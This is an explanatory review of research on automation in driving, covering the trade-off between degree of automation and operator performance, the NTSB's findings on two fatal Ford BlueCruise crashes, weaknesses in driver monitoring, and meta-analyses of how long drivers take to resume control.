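If automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails, designers need to know how both effects change as they automate more. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues addressed this with a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 18 experiments. They expected a pattern now known as the lumberjack effect, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

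The meta-analysis measured the degree of automation instead of using SAE's levels. The degree is higher when a system does more of the work at a given stage or takes over stages further along the sequence, which runs from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In increasing order of automation, a system may offer a list of options, choose one unless the person objects, or decide alone.

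Most of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by result, counting two results as tied if they did not differ significantly. Kendall's tau, a correlation for rankings, measures how well the two rankings match, from −1 if they are exactly opposite to 1 if they are identical.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | Statistically significant? |
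|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | No |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Barely |
| Performance when the person has to resume the task | 9 | −0.34 | Yes |

The benefit in normal operation is the most solid result. The decline in performance after a failure is less consistent, and the effect on awareness is less consistent still. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no change and two found that it rose. The awareness result reached the usual threshold for significance only because the team tested for a change in the direction they had predicted, and it would have missed that threshold in a test that allowed for either direction. The figures measure how consistently performance falls as automation increases,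 not how far it falls, so a designer can't tell from a tau of −0.34 whether an operator will be a tenth of a second or ten seconds slower.

The team found that performance after a failure worsened most sharply between systems that only analyse information and systems that also choose what to do. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Their explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember an answer better when they come up with it themselves. They recommended that people keep some part in deciding and acting wherever a difficult return to manual control is a serious concern.

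This is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's experiment, but the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the same team.

For driving, the boundary would fall between a car that warns its driver about a vehicle in the blind spot and one that steers or brakes for the driver. SAE Levels 1 and above all fall in the second category, because even adaptive cruise control chooses a speed. The boundary is therefore more useful as an argument for warning systems than as a way to choose between Levels 1, 2 and 3.

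### Do the findings hold outside the laboratory?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they noted that 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, mostly on laboratory tasks that people can learn in a few hours. The other four used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell significantly as automation increased.

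These null results carry limited weight. One of the three experiments had only six participants, and another had three in each condition, so either could easily have missed a real effect. Still, good evidence from professionals was lacking, and the meta-analysis included general advice for designers with no warning about this gap.

Jamieson and Skraaning then published an experiment of their own, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, running test procedures on a computerised system with four settings, from fully manual to highly automated. During each session a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice the leak and close it off by other means. More automation did not reduce workload or make crews worse at handling the fault. Situation awareness rose with the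 degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in it.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most serious objection is that the procedure system worked as designed throughout, and only the valve failed. A system that helps crews to manage faults might well be more useful the more it does. They also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, which shows knowledge of the plant but not whether they knew at the time that the valve was open. The experiment also did not measure performance in normal operation, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at the higher settings.

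Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, responded to the point about the amount of data by adding results from two more scenarios in the same series. They again found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance, this time with enough data to detect a reasonably large effect. They still doubted that the trade-off applies to complex work.

The added data make a large effect on these crews unlikely, but they don't address the other objections. A stuck valve is a realistic problem, and automation often has to work with faulty equipment, but the experiment can't show what happens when the automation itself gives wrong instructions or stops. Research on similar work has also suggested the opposite. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that more automation improved performance and lowered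 workload, but reduced situation awareness. The trade-off is best treated as a tendency that depends on the task, the training and the kind of failure, and Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how far it applies in real workplaces.

Ordinary drivers are in some ways more like the students than the nuclear crews, because they have little training in the automation, usually work alone, and may have only seconds to act. Evidence for the argument comes from driving as well as from laboratory tasks in other fields. In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, every participant left the road when the automation failed just before a bend while they were busy with a task on a display inside the car.

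Drivers do better when failures are frequent and easy to see. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, in which drivers had to intervene about once every three minutes. They responded quickly to a crossing pedestrian, a stop sign or a braking car ahead, but often missed failures at low speed. In one of these, the automation slowed the car to 11 km/h on the approach to a red light and then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction, so the car would roll through unless the driver braked. Drivers had little reason to suspect a problem because the car was already slowing for the light.

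These driving experiments cover only a narrow range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of vehicle automation and found that many used similar takeover scenarios and only two examined failures that spread from another part of the system, such as a faulty sensor. Automation that acts on wrong information without warning may be harder to notice than automation that switches off, and there is very little evidence on how drivers respond to it.

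### When automation improves awareness

Automation can also make people more aware, because they can use the attention they no longer need for steering to look around. The military convoy drivers who had been asked to look out for objects did this. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task in which the work was divided between person and computer in different ways. Their awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, perhaps because they had more time to follow what was happening.

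Automation seems to improve situation awareness only when people have a reason to watch and nothing else to do. Ma and Kaber found in 2005 that adaptive cruise control could improve drivers' situation awareness, but that using a mobile phone removed the benefit. The benefit may also fade during a drive as people become less engaged and turn to other things. This could explain some of the conflict between experiments, since participants have little opportunity to become distracted in a short session with a single task.

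Clearer displays may help to preserve awareness. Slides hosted by NASA recommend transparency (showing people what the automation is doing and why) to reduce the harm when it fails. Some experiments support this, including one in which Seppelt and Lee made the limits of adaptive cruise control visible to drivers. The 2014 meta-analysis found no such benefit when it compared experiments with different displays, but it had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

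At Level 2, a driver who uses the attention freed by automation to watch the traffic could have better situation awareness than someone driving manually. This is much less likely at Level 3, where the main attraction is being free to do something else.

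## Why people fail to watch partly automated cars, and what driver monitoring can do

A Level 2 driver has to watch for hazards whenever the system is on, but may go months without meeting one the system misses. People are bad at this kind of job. Some of the best evidence of how they fail comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes in which, the board concluded, Ford drivers had relied too heavily on the automation.

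### How attention slips

The longer people watch for something rare, the more often they miss it. Psychologists call this vigilance decline. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with a task modelled on wartime radar work. People watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more double jumps after the first half hour. The slower reactions that some researchers found after 40 minutes of Level 2 driving may be the same effect.

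Rare hazards are also harder to spot, even when people watch only briefly. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very brief clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to be right 80% of the time, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious ones in 57% of trials. The viewers were not driving, but the hazard rate on an empty motorway at night is much closer to 1% than to 50%.

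Overreliance means using an automated system without properly checking it, or using it in conditions it wasn't designed for. It tends to grow as people have good experiences with the system. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those whose system had been steadily reliable missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between more and less reliable.

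It is understandable that drivers check less. Suppose a Level 2 system misses a serious hazard once every 50,000 miles (an invented figure). Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with it would go five years, on average, before the first miss. By then, they would have plenty of evidence that they don't need to watch the road.

Drivers' beliefs about their cars also depend on the product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. According to the NTSB, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more non-driving tasks. Advertising may play a part. Fortune (2026) describes a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with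 her eyes closed.

Drivers can rely too much on the car even when they are watching the road. *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview for the IIHS, cites studies in which people saw a hazard developing ahead but did not intervene, because they trusted the car to deal with it. In one, by Victor and colleagues in 2018, drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it with their hands on the wheel.

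With their hands off the wheel, drivers using hands-free systems also can't feel a steering problem. They have to see it and then reach for the wheel. It is hard to tell how much difference this makes, because drivers have also disengaged from driving while using systems that told them to keep their hands on the wheel. Before a fatal crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla's Level 2 system was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

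### Two Ford crashes in eight days

Both cars in the 2026 report were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. They were running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped motorways at up to 80 mph. Each hit a car stopped in a traffic lane at night.

| | San Antonio, Texas, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
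| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Deaths | Driver of the stationary car | Drivers of two stationary cars |
| Time in which the driver could have seen the stationary car | About 12 seconds | At most about 5 seconds; nearly 8 at the speed limit |
| Last warning to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | 4 seconds on the centre screen, 1 second on the road | On the windscreen throughout |
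| Braking or evasive steering | None by driver or system | None by driver or system |
| Alcohol | Very high level in the driver of the stationary car; no signs in the Ford driver | Ford driver at roughly twice the legal standard |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each of these glances he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that US guidelines for in-car devices recommend, but his glances at the road were too short for him to work out that the car ahead was not moving. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The road was straight and lit, and a driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time.

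An experiment on manual driving gives some idea of how glances away from the road affect drivers' responses to hazards. Horrey and Wickens had drivers in a simulator face a hazard just after looking back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often.

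The car did not brake either, and its cruise control would not have done so even if its sensors had detected the stationary car. Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, unless the sensors have previously registered them moving. Radar can confuse a stopped car with a sign or a bridge, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The separate automatic emergency braking system was switched on but did not detect a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to react to a stationary car at such speeds in the dark. The driver was the only real safeguard in that situation but had little chance of knowing it. The owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it does not specifically say that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above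 65 mph.

In Philadelphia, one car had broken down in the left lane and the driver of another had stopped behind it to help. A camera image from two seconds before the crash shows the Ford's driver facing forward and holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The board estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal standard of 0.08, and thought cannabis might have worsened her impairment.

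Speeding also contributed to the Philadelphia crash. At 45 mph the driver would have had up to three more seconds to see the stopped cars, and the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help. Ford sells a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise can run without it, and the evidence suggests that it was off. Even with it on, drivers can choose to go 20 mph over the limit. The driver may also have had less than five seconds to see the stopped cars, because a car ahead of her swerved around them at the last moment and may have hidden them until then.

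The San Antonio crash is the better evidence of overreliance, because the driver showed no signs of drinking, knew the system and had a clear view. The drunk driver, who was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone with a phone in her hand, could easily have crashed a car with no automation. Even in San Antonio, the NTSB had to infer overreliance from the driver's glances and the warnings he had received, because he declined to be interviewed. People also crash ordinary cars while looking at navigation screens. But the automation held the car in its lane at 75 mph while he looked down for four seconds out of five, and a manual driver would probably have needed to look up for longer just to keep the car straight.

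Replying to the findings in a statement carried by ArcaMax, a news syndicate, Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in "these incidents". The first point is fair but doesn't answer the board's complaint, which was about how Ford had designed the system. The second is misleading because in San Antonio only the driver of the stationary car had been drinking. That may explain why he had stopped there, but not why the Ford hit him. Reporter David Shepardson gives a more accurate version of Ford's position, that alcohol had impaired one of the two Mach-E drivers.

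Ford also promised to take the board's recommendations "under serious consideration". The NTSB wrote to the company on 14 April 2026 asking for a reply within 90 days. The board wants new cars with BlueCruise to have better driver monitoring, tighter limits on speeding, and emergency braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is on. According to the trade outlet CBT News, the board concluded that both crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise.

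Use of Ford's BlueCruise is growing, and drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with it (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, 2026). A second generation, due in 2027, will drive from motorway entrance to exit while the driver watches (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*, 2026). This could make it harder for drivers to keep watching. Research cited by the NTSB found that drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with a manufacturer's later system, which steered for longer without a break, than with its earlier one.

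### How a car checks on its driver

A driver monitoring system can use the steering wheel, a camera or both. The older method uses a sensor to measure torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the wheel. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque. Torque is inexpensive to measure but doesn't show where the driver is looking, and some drivers defeat the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel.

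A camera gives more direct evidence. Ford's sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software divides the view into zones, such as the centre screen, the instrument panel, the side windows and the footwells, and only the windscreen counts as attentive. In the 2022 cars, a timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the windscreen, and the warnings then escalate:

1. After five seconds, a message appears on the instrument panel and a chime sounds. If the driver is already looking at the panel, the chime waits another three seconds.
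2. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning the driver can feel.
3. If that fails as well, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane markings.

Neither Ford driver reached the second step. In San Antonio, this was because any look at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without getting a warning, despite spending 96% of the time not looking at the road. The San Antonio driver looked away for less than 4.8 seconds at a time, and in the last five seconds the software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

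The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness: the camera cannot distinguish a driver watching the road from one reading a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB put a test driver in the same model, seated in the same position, and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded his gaze as on the windscreen, because the camera on the steering column sees the driver's face but not what is between the wheel and the windscreen. The system was also not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

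### What the test protocols require

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, already has stricter standards. It gives its top ratings only to cars that track the driver's eyes or head. Its protocol calls for a warning when the driver looks away for more than three seconds at a time. It also requires the system to detect repeated short glances away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The system must also detect a phone held near the upper part of the steering wheel.

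The IIHS has rated the safeguards on Level 2 systems since 2024. Its tests check some of the same things, including how accurately the system tracks the driver's eyes and head and whether it detects that the driver is holding a phone-sized object. They focus more on misuse, for example by checking whether a weight on the wheel registers as a hand. Mueller, whose research the ratings are based on, says they also cover how the warnings escalate and what the car does if the driver never responds.

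A good rating does not guarantee that a system is safe. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, but they disagreed about some of the same cars. The NTSB takes this as a sign that there is still no agreement on what makes a Level 2 system safe. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, while the United States has no such requirement.

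In San Antonio, the European three-second limit would have brought the driver's second warning forward by at least two seconds, to ten seconds or more before the crash, which might have been early enough to help. The European rule on repeated glances is less certain to have helped. By the board's count, he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this seems to include the run-up to his first warning, most of which came slightly before those 30 seconds. If he then looked at the road for two seconds, the rule's count of time spent looking away would have restarted, and it might not have reached ten seconds before he hit the car.

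### Whether warnings change behaviour

Warnings are quite good at getting drivers to look back at the road. In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver looking at the road again three seconds after its warning. But she was probably looking at her phone again within half a minute, this time where the camera could not detect it. The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time he went back to the screen.

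Studies of everyday driving suggest that this is common. In an IIHS study cited by the NTSB, drivers using a hands-on Level 2 system got a first warning for taking their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. The researchers found that drivers soon learned to respond before a warning escalated, but that this did not make them more attentive overall.

Mueller notes that some warning strategies work better than others. A system that counts repeated glances is harder to satisfy without watching the road. But no camera can confirm that a driver looking at a hazard has understood it or intends to respond. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problems with these systems are long-standing and that "more work is needed".

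### The paid safety driver in Tempe

Paid safety drivers can fail to watch the road, just as owners of Level 2 cars can. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a prototype for a Level 4 robotaxi, but in practice its safety driver had the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking down while a television programme streamed on her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera faced the driver, but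 the company rarely reviewed the recordings.

This driver had training, explicit instructions and a job to lose, and she still stopped watching. Her employer could have made that less likely by putting a second person in the car or using a monitoring system that raised an alarm when she looked away. Professionals may well be better at watching than ordinary owners on average, and one crash can't show otherwise.

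### Sharing control or taking turns

Driver monitoring is meant to keep people doing a job that does not suit them. The alternative is to change the job, and the two main ways to do that are shared control and traded control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate between the two. In shared control, the person and the automation do the same task at the same time, while in traded control they take turns. Level 2 is mostly a form of traded control, in which the automation steers while the person supervises and occasionally takes over.

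They debate haptic shared control, in which a motor applies a guiding force to the steering wheel and the driver can follow it or push against it. Because the driver is already steering, they don't have to rejoin the task if the system fails to notice a broken-down car. De Winter and Dodou objected in an earlier paper that this improves performance only slightly compared with manual driving. Abbink replies that the aim is to keep people in the loop so that they can catch the automation's mistakes, not to improve performance.

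Some cars on sale have a mild version, called cooperative steering, which lets the driver make small corrections within the lane without switching the system off. A study cited by the NTSB found that drivers stay more engaged when the system yields easily to their steering. The car then keeps to the centre of the lane less precisely, and because drivers can feel this, they are less inclined to rely on it completely. Drivers get this benefit only if they hold the wheel. BlueCruise allowed cooperative steering but did not require it in hands-free mode, and neither driver was using it before the crashes.

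De Winter and colleagues agree that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading it works better in simple ones. This is plausible, but they note that only a few experiments have compared the two directly. It also doesn't justify Level 2 on a quiet motorway. The road leading to the San Antonio crash was very simple, and the arrangement failed there because the driver still had to supervise.

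Trading control between driver and car makes more sense when whichever is not driving does not have to watch, as at Level 3. This spares people the task they are worst at, but it means they have not been following the traffic when they have to take over.

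## How long drivers take to resume control

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. If there is no request, as can happen at Level 2, it starts at the critical event, such as when the car ahead brakes. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The range is wide partly because the drivers were doing different things in situations that varied in urgency, and partly because researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete.

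### The steps of a takeover

A driver typing on a phone in a Level 3 car hears a chime, because a crash has blocked the lane ahead. To take over, the driver has to:

1. notice the chime and recognise it as a takeover request;
2. look up at the road;
3. put down the phone and get their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals;
4. work out where the other vehicles are and what they are doing;
5. choose between braking and changing lane;
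6. brake or steer.

The steps overlap, since people can look at the road while they put a phone down. Some activities also let drivers start before the takeover request. Shi and Bengler point out in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (2022) that someone listening to music can already be watching the traffic when the request comes, while someone playing Tetris can't.

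Drivers can take longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to notice and understand the request, as an experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues found. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites two experiments in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed from one traffic situation to another. These results suggest that the third step depends mainly on what drivers are holding, and that complicated traffic slows the fourth and fifth. A remote operator who has to start driving goes through similar steps, and transmission delay adds to the time.

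### What counts as taking over

The international standard ISO 21959 defines the end of takeover time as "the start of manual driving". According to Liang and colleagues, researchers interpret this in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with hands on the wheel. Others measure until the driver's first conscious input, which they usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

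The measured time can differ by several seconds depending on which action counts as resuming control. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists a simulator study in which drivers who had been reading a magazine looked back at the road after 1.3 to 1.4 seconds but took 5.7 to 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. There was no traffic and nothing to avoid, so they had no reason to hurry.

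In a simulator experiment by Favarò and colleagues, 36 drivers had to take over just before a bend. The most common time was 1.29 seconds for the first steering input, 4.27 seconds for the accelerator and 5.11 seconds for the brake. Everyone steered first because the road was about to turn. If the researchers had counted only braking, the measured takeover time would have been about four times as long.

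A very sensitive threshold detects takeovers too early. When the researchers counted any movement of the controls, the computer registered takeovers after about a thousandth of a second, because the car vibrated and some drivers were resting their hands on the wheel. So the researchers inspected a plot of each driver's steering and marked where the first consistent turn in the right direction began.

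### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues included only studies that measured the time until the driver intervened by braking, steering or pressing a button. The 129 studies had 4,556 participants in total, and only five of the studies used a real car. The team compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect, and looked for correlations across all the studies. They also fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant.

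The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each influence multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. A factor of 1.26, for example, means drivers take 26% longer.

| Change | Average difference within experiments | Factor in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | 1.59 (low urgency instead of high) |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | 1.26 |
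| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s* | Not included |
| Other traffic to take into account | +0.49 s* | 1.20 |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | 1.10 |
| Request that drivers could anticipate | −0.54 s* | Not included |
| Some takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Not included |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Not included |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s* | 0.81 (sound instead of no sound) |
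| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s* | 0.84 (vibration instead of no vibration) |
| Older drivers | No clear effect | No significant effect |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Urgency has the most consistent effect on takeover time. Drivers take longer to resume control when they are given more time, and the highest average in the collection came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from braking research between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. A long takeover time therefore doesn't show that the driver couldn't have been faster, and the overall mean of 2.72 seconds is a poor measure of how fast drivers can take over.

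What drivers have in their hands matters more than what they are thinking about. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of listening tasks or mentally demanding tasks once they had allowed for the other influences. Shi and Bengler reached a similar conclusion from Level 3 experiments alone. They report differences in standard deviations. If takeover times have a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds, which is typical of these experiments, their results convert roughly as follows:

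| Comparison | Effect size | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Doing an active task instead of monitoring | 0.66 | 0.8 s |
| Having to put something away | 0.63 | 0.8 s |
| Visual task instead of a non-visual one | 0.33 | 0.4 s |
| Task that uses different mental processes from driving | 0.10 | 0.1 s |

Shi and Bengler expected the kind of thinking drivers were doing to affect how quickly they resumed control, because psychologists have found that people switch more slowly between tasks that use different senses. It does seem to have an effect, but one so small that designers could reasonably ignore it. They would do better to provide a place where drivers can quickly put down a book or a drink, as Shi and Bengler suggest, or to put films and messages on a fixed screen, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

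Practice is a reason to distrust many of the published averages. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Owners of a reliable Level 3 car would get little of this practice, as Bainbridge's last irony predicts, and their first real takeover could come months after buying it.

A visual signal alone makes a poor takeover request, because a driver who is reading may not see it. The 1.41-second advantage for sound comes from only a few comparisons, but Favarò and colleagues' experiment supports it. All their participants got both a sound and an icon on the central screen, and half said afterwards that they had not noticed the icon.

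Six experiments comparing groups with average ages as far apart as 20 and 70 found no consistent difference in takeover time, although older people are slower in simple reaction tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks. Liang and colleagues list one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. In Favarò and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, drivers over 55 were the fastest to steer at 55 mph, but with only 12 people in each age group this could easily be chance. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (Gold, Happee and Bengler, 2018) reports only a minor effect of age across 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments.

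### A disagreement about traffic

NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, describes a newer meta-regression by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis that contradicts some of these results. It relates the results of 51 studies of Levels 2 and 3 to the conditions in each. Like Zhang and colleagues, Sekadakis and Yannis found that drivers took longer when they had more time, by 1.8% for each extra second. Drivers were 64.7% faster with a takeover request than without one, and 14.8% faster with a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road.

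For sudden takeovers, the safer guide to the effect of traffic is a 2016 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which drivers took longer to resume control in heavier traffic. Younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic, and the older group showed nearly the same pattern. Sekadakis and Yannis found the opposite in a regression across studies, with takeover times 10.8% shorter for each step up from free-flowing to dense traffic. They think that busy roads keep drivers more attentive, which is plausible. However, the experiment used the same type of request throughout, whereas studies with heavier traffic may differ from the others in many ways that a regression can't fully adjust for.

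The two analyses also differ on urgency. Sekadakis and Yannis associate urgent takeover requests with 36.7% longer takeover times, which seems inconsistent with their finding that drivers with less time respond faster. One possible explanation is that "urgent" describes the style of the alert in their analysis and the danger on the road in Zhang's. The 64.7% benefit that Sekadakis and Yannis attribute to takeover requests also looks too large, since the 0.58-second difference within experiments is only about a fifth of the average takeover time.

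### Whether the level itself makes a difference

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average takeover time was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. This is not a fair comparison, because participants in the Level 3 experiments more often had another task and more time to respond.

The combined model allows a fairer comparison because it can hold task and urgency equal. For an urgent takeover with an audible request, a visual task, nothing in the hands and no other traffic, it estimates a takeover time of 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at Level 3 and above. Level therefore still seems to affect takeover time, adding roughly half a second when the situation is urgent. That is an increase of about a third, almost the same proportion as in the raw averages.

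Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to longer time budgets, lower urgency and more use of handheld devices at the higher levels. These factors can explain only part of it, because the model already adjusts for them, though only roughly. It counts every situation with up to eight seconds to a collision as highly urgent, so it groups a Level 2 driver who has two seconds with a Level 3 driver who has seven.

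A more likely explanation is that people at Level 2 are told to watch the road, so they already partly understand the scene when timing begins. Shi and Bengler's results support this. In their studies, which all used Level 3 systems, participants who had only been monitoring took over faster than those who had been busy with something else. If this is right, the advantage comes from watching the road rather than from the level of automation, and a Level 2 driver who looks at a phone loses it.

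The half-second estimate is uncertain because only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2 and the model mostly compares results from different experiments. Zhang and colleagues also left out studies that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, as many Level 2 cars on sale do. Drivers of those cars may well resume control faster.

According to the model, in an urgent takeover with an audible request, a Level 2 driver watching an empty road with nothing in their hands would take about 1.5 seconds to resume control. A Level 3 driver reading a handheld device in traffic would take about 3.3 seconds. The higher level multiplies the time by only 1.33, and the task, the device and the traffic together multiply it by 1.66.

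### Why test drivers on real roads look faster

California used to require companies testing automated cars on public roads to report how long their test drivers took to resume control. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues say the reports covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. This is less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's mainly simulator-based collection.

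The drivers are probably the main reason for the gap. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), which covers the first year of the California reports, describes test drivers who had rigorous formal training and were constantly alert. Their job was to watch the car and take over whenever they felt it necessary. Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take over after a system failure, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84. In an earlier study cited by Dixit and colleagues, drivers took 0.82 seconds to brake in a test car and about 0.27 seconds longer in a car they owned. The California drivers were therefore about as quick as people who are already driving, as one would expect if they were watching the road and weren't holding anything they had to put down.

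Companies also had some freedom in what they measured. The state asked for the time until the driver "assumed manual control" but did not specify whether this meant steering, braking or accelerating, as Favarò and colleagues point out in their simulator report. This may explain some of the variation between manufacturers. A few companies reported only that their drivers took less than a second, and Dixit and colleagues could not use this information.

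Many of the simulator experiments take place on motorways, but of the 652 takeovers after system failures in Dixit and colleagues' data, 639 happened on ordinary streets and 13 on motorways. The average time on motorways was 1.00 second, but 13 cases are too few to show a real difference from ordinary streets.

Simulators may also make people slower, since nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and colleagues, cited by Favarò and colleagues, drivers with no other task took 4.56 seconds to resume control in a simulator and 3.08 seconds in a real Tesla. These figures are longer than most because the researchers timed the whole action rather than just the first input. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and realistic simulators, but they had too few studies in real cars to settle the question.

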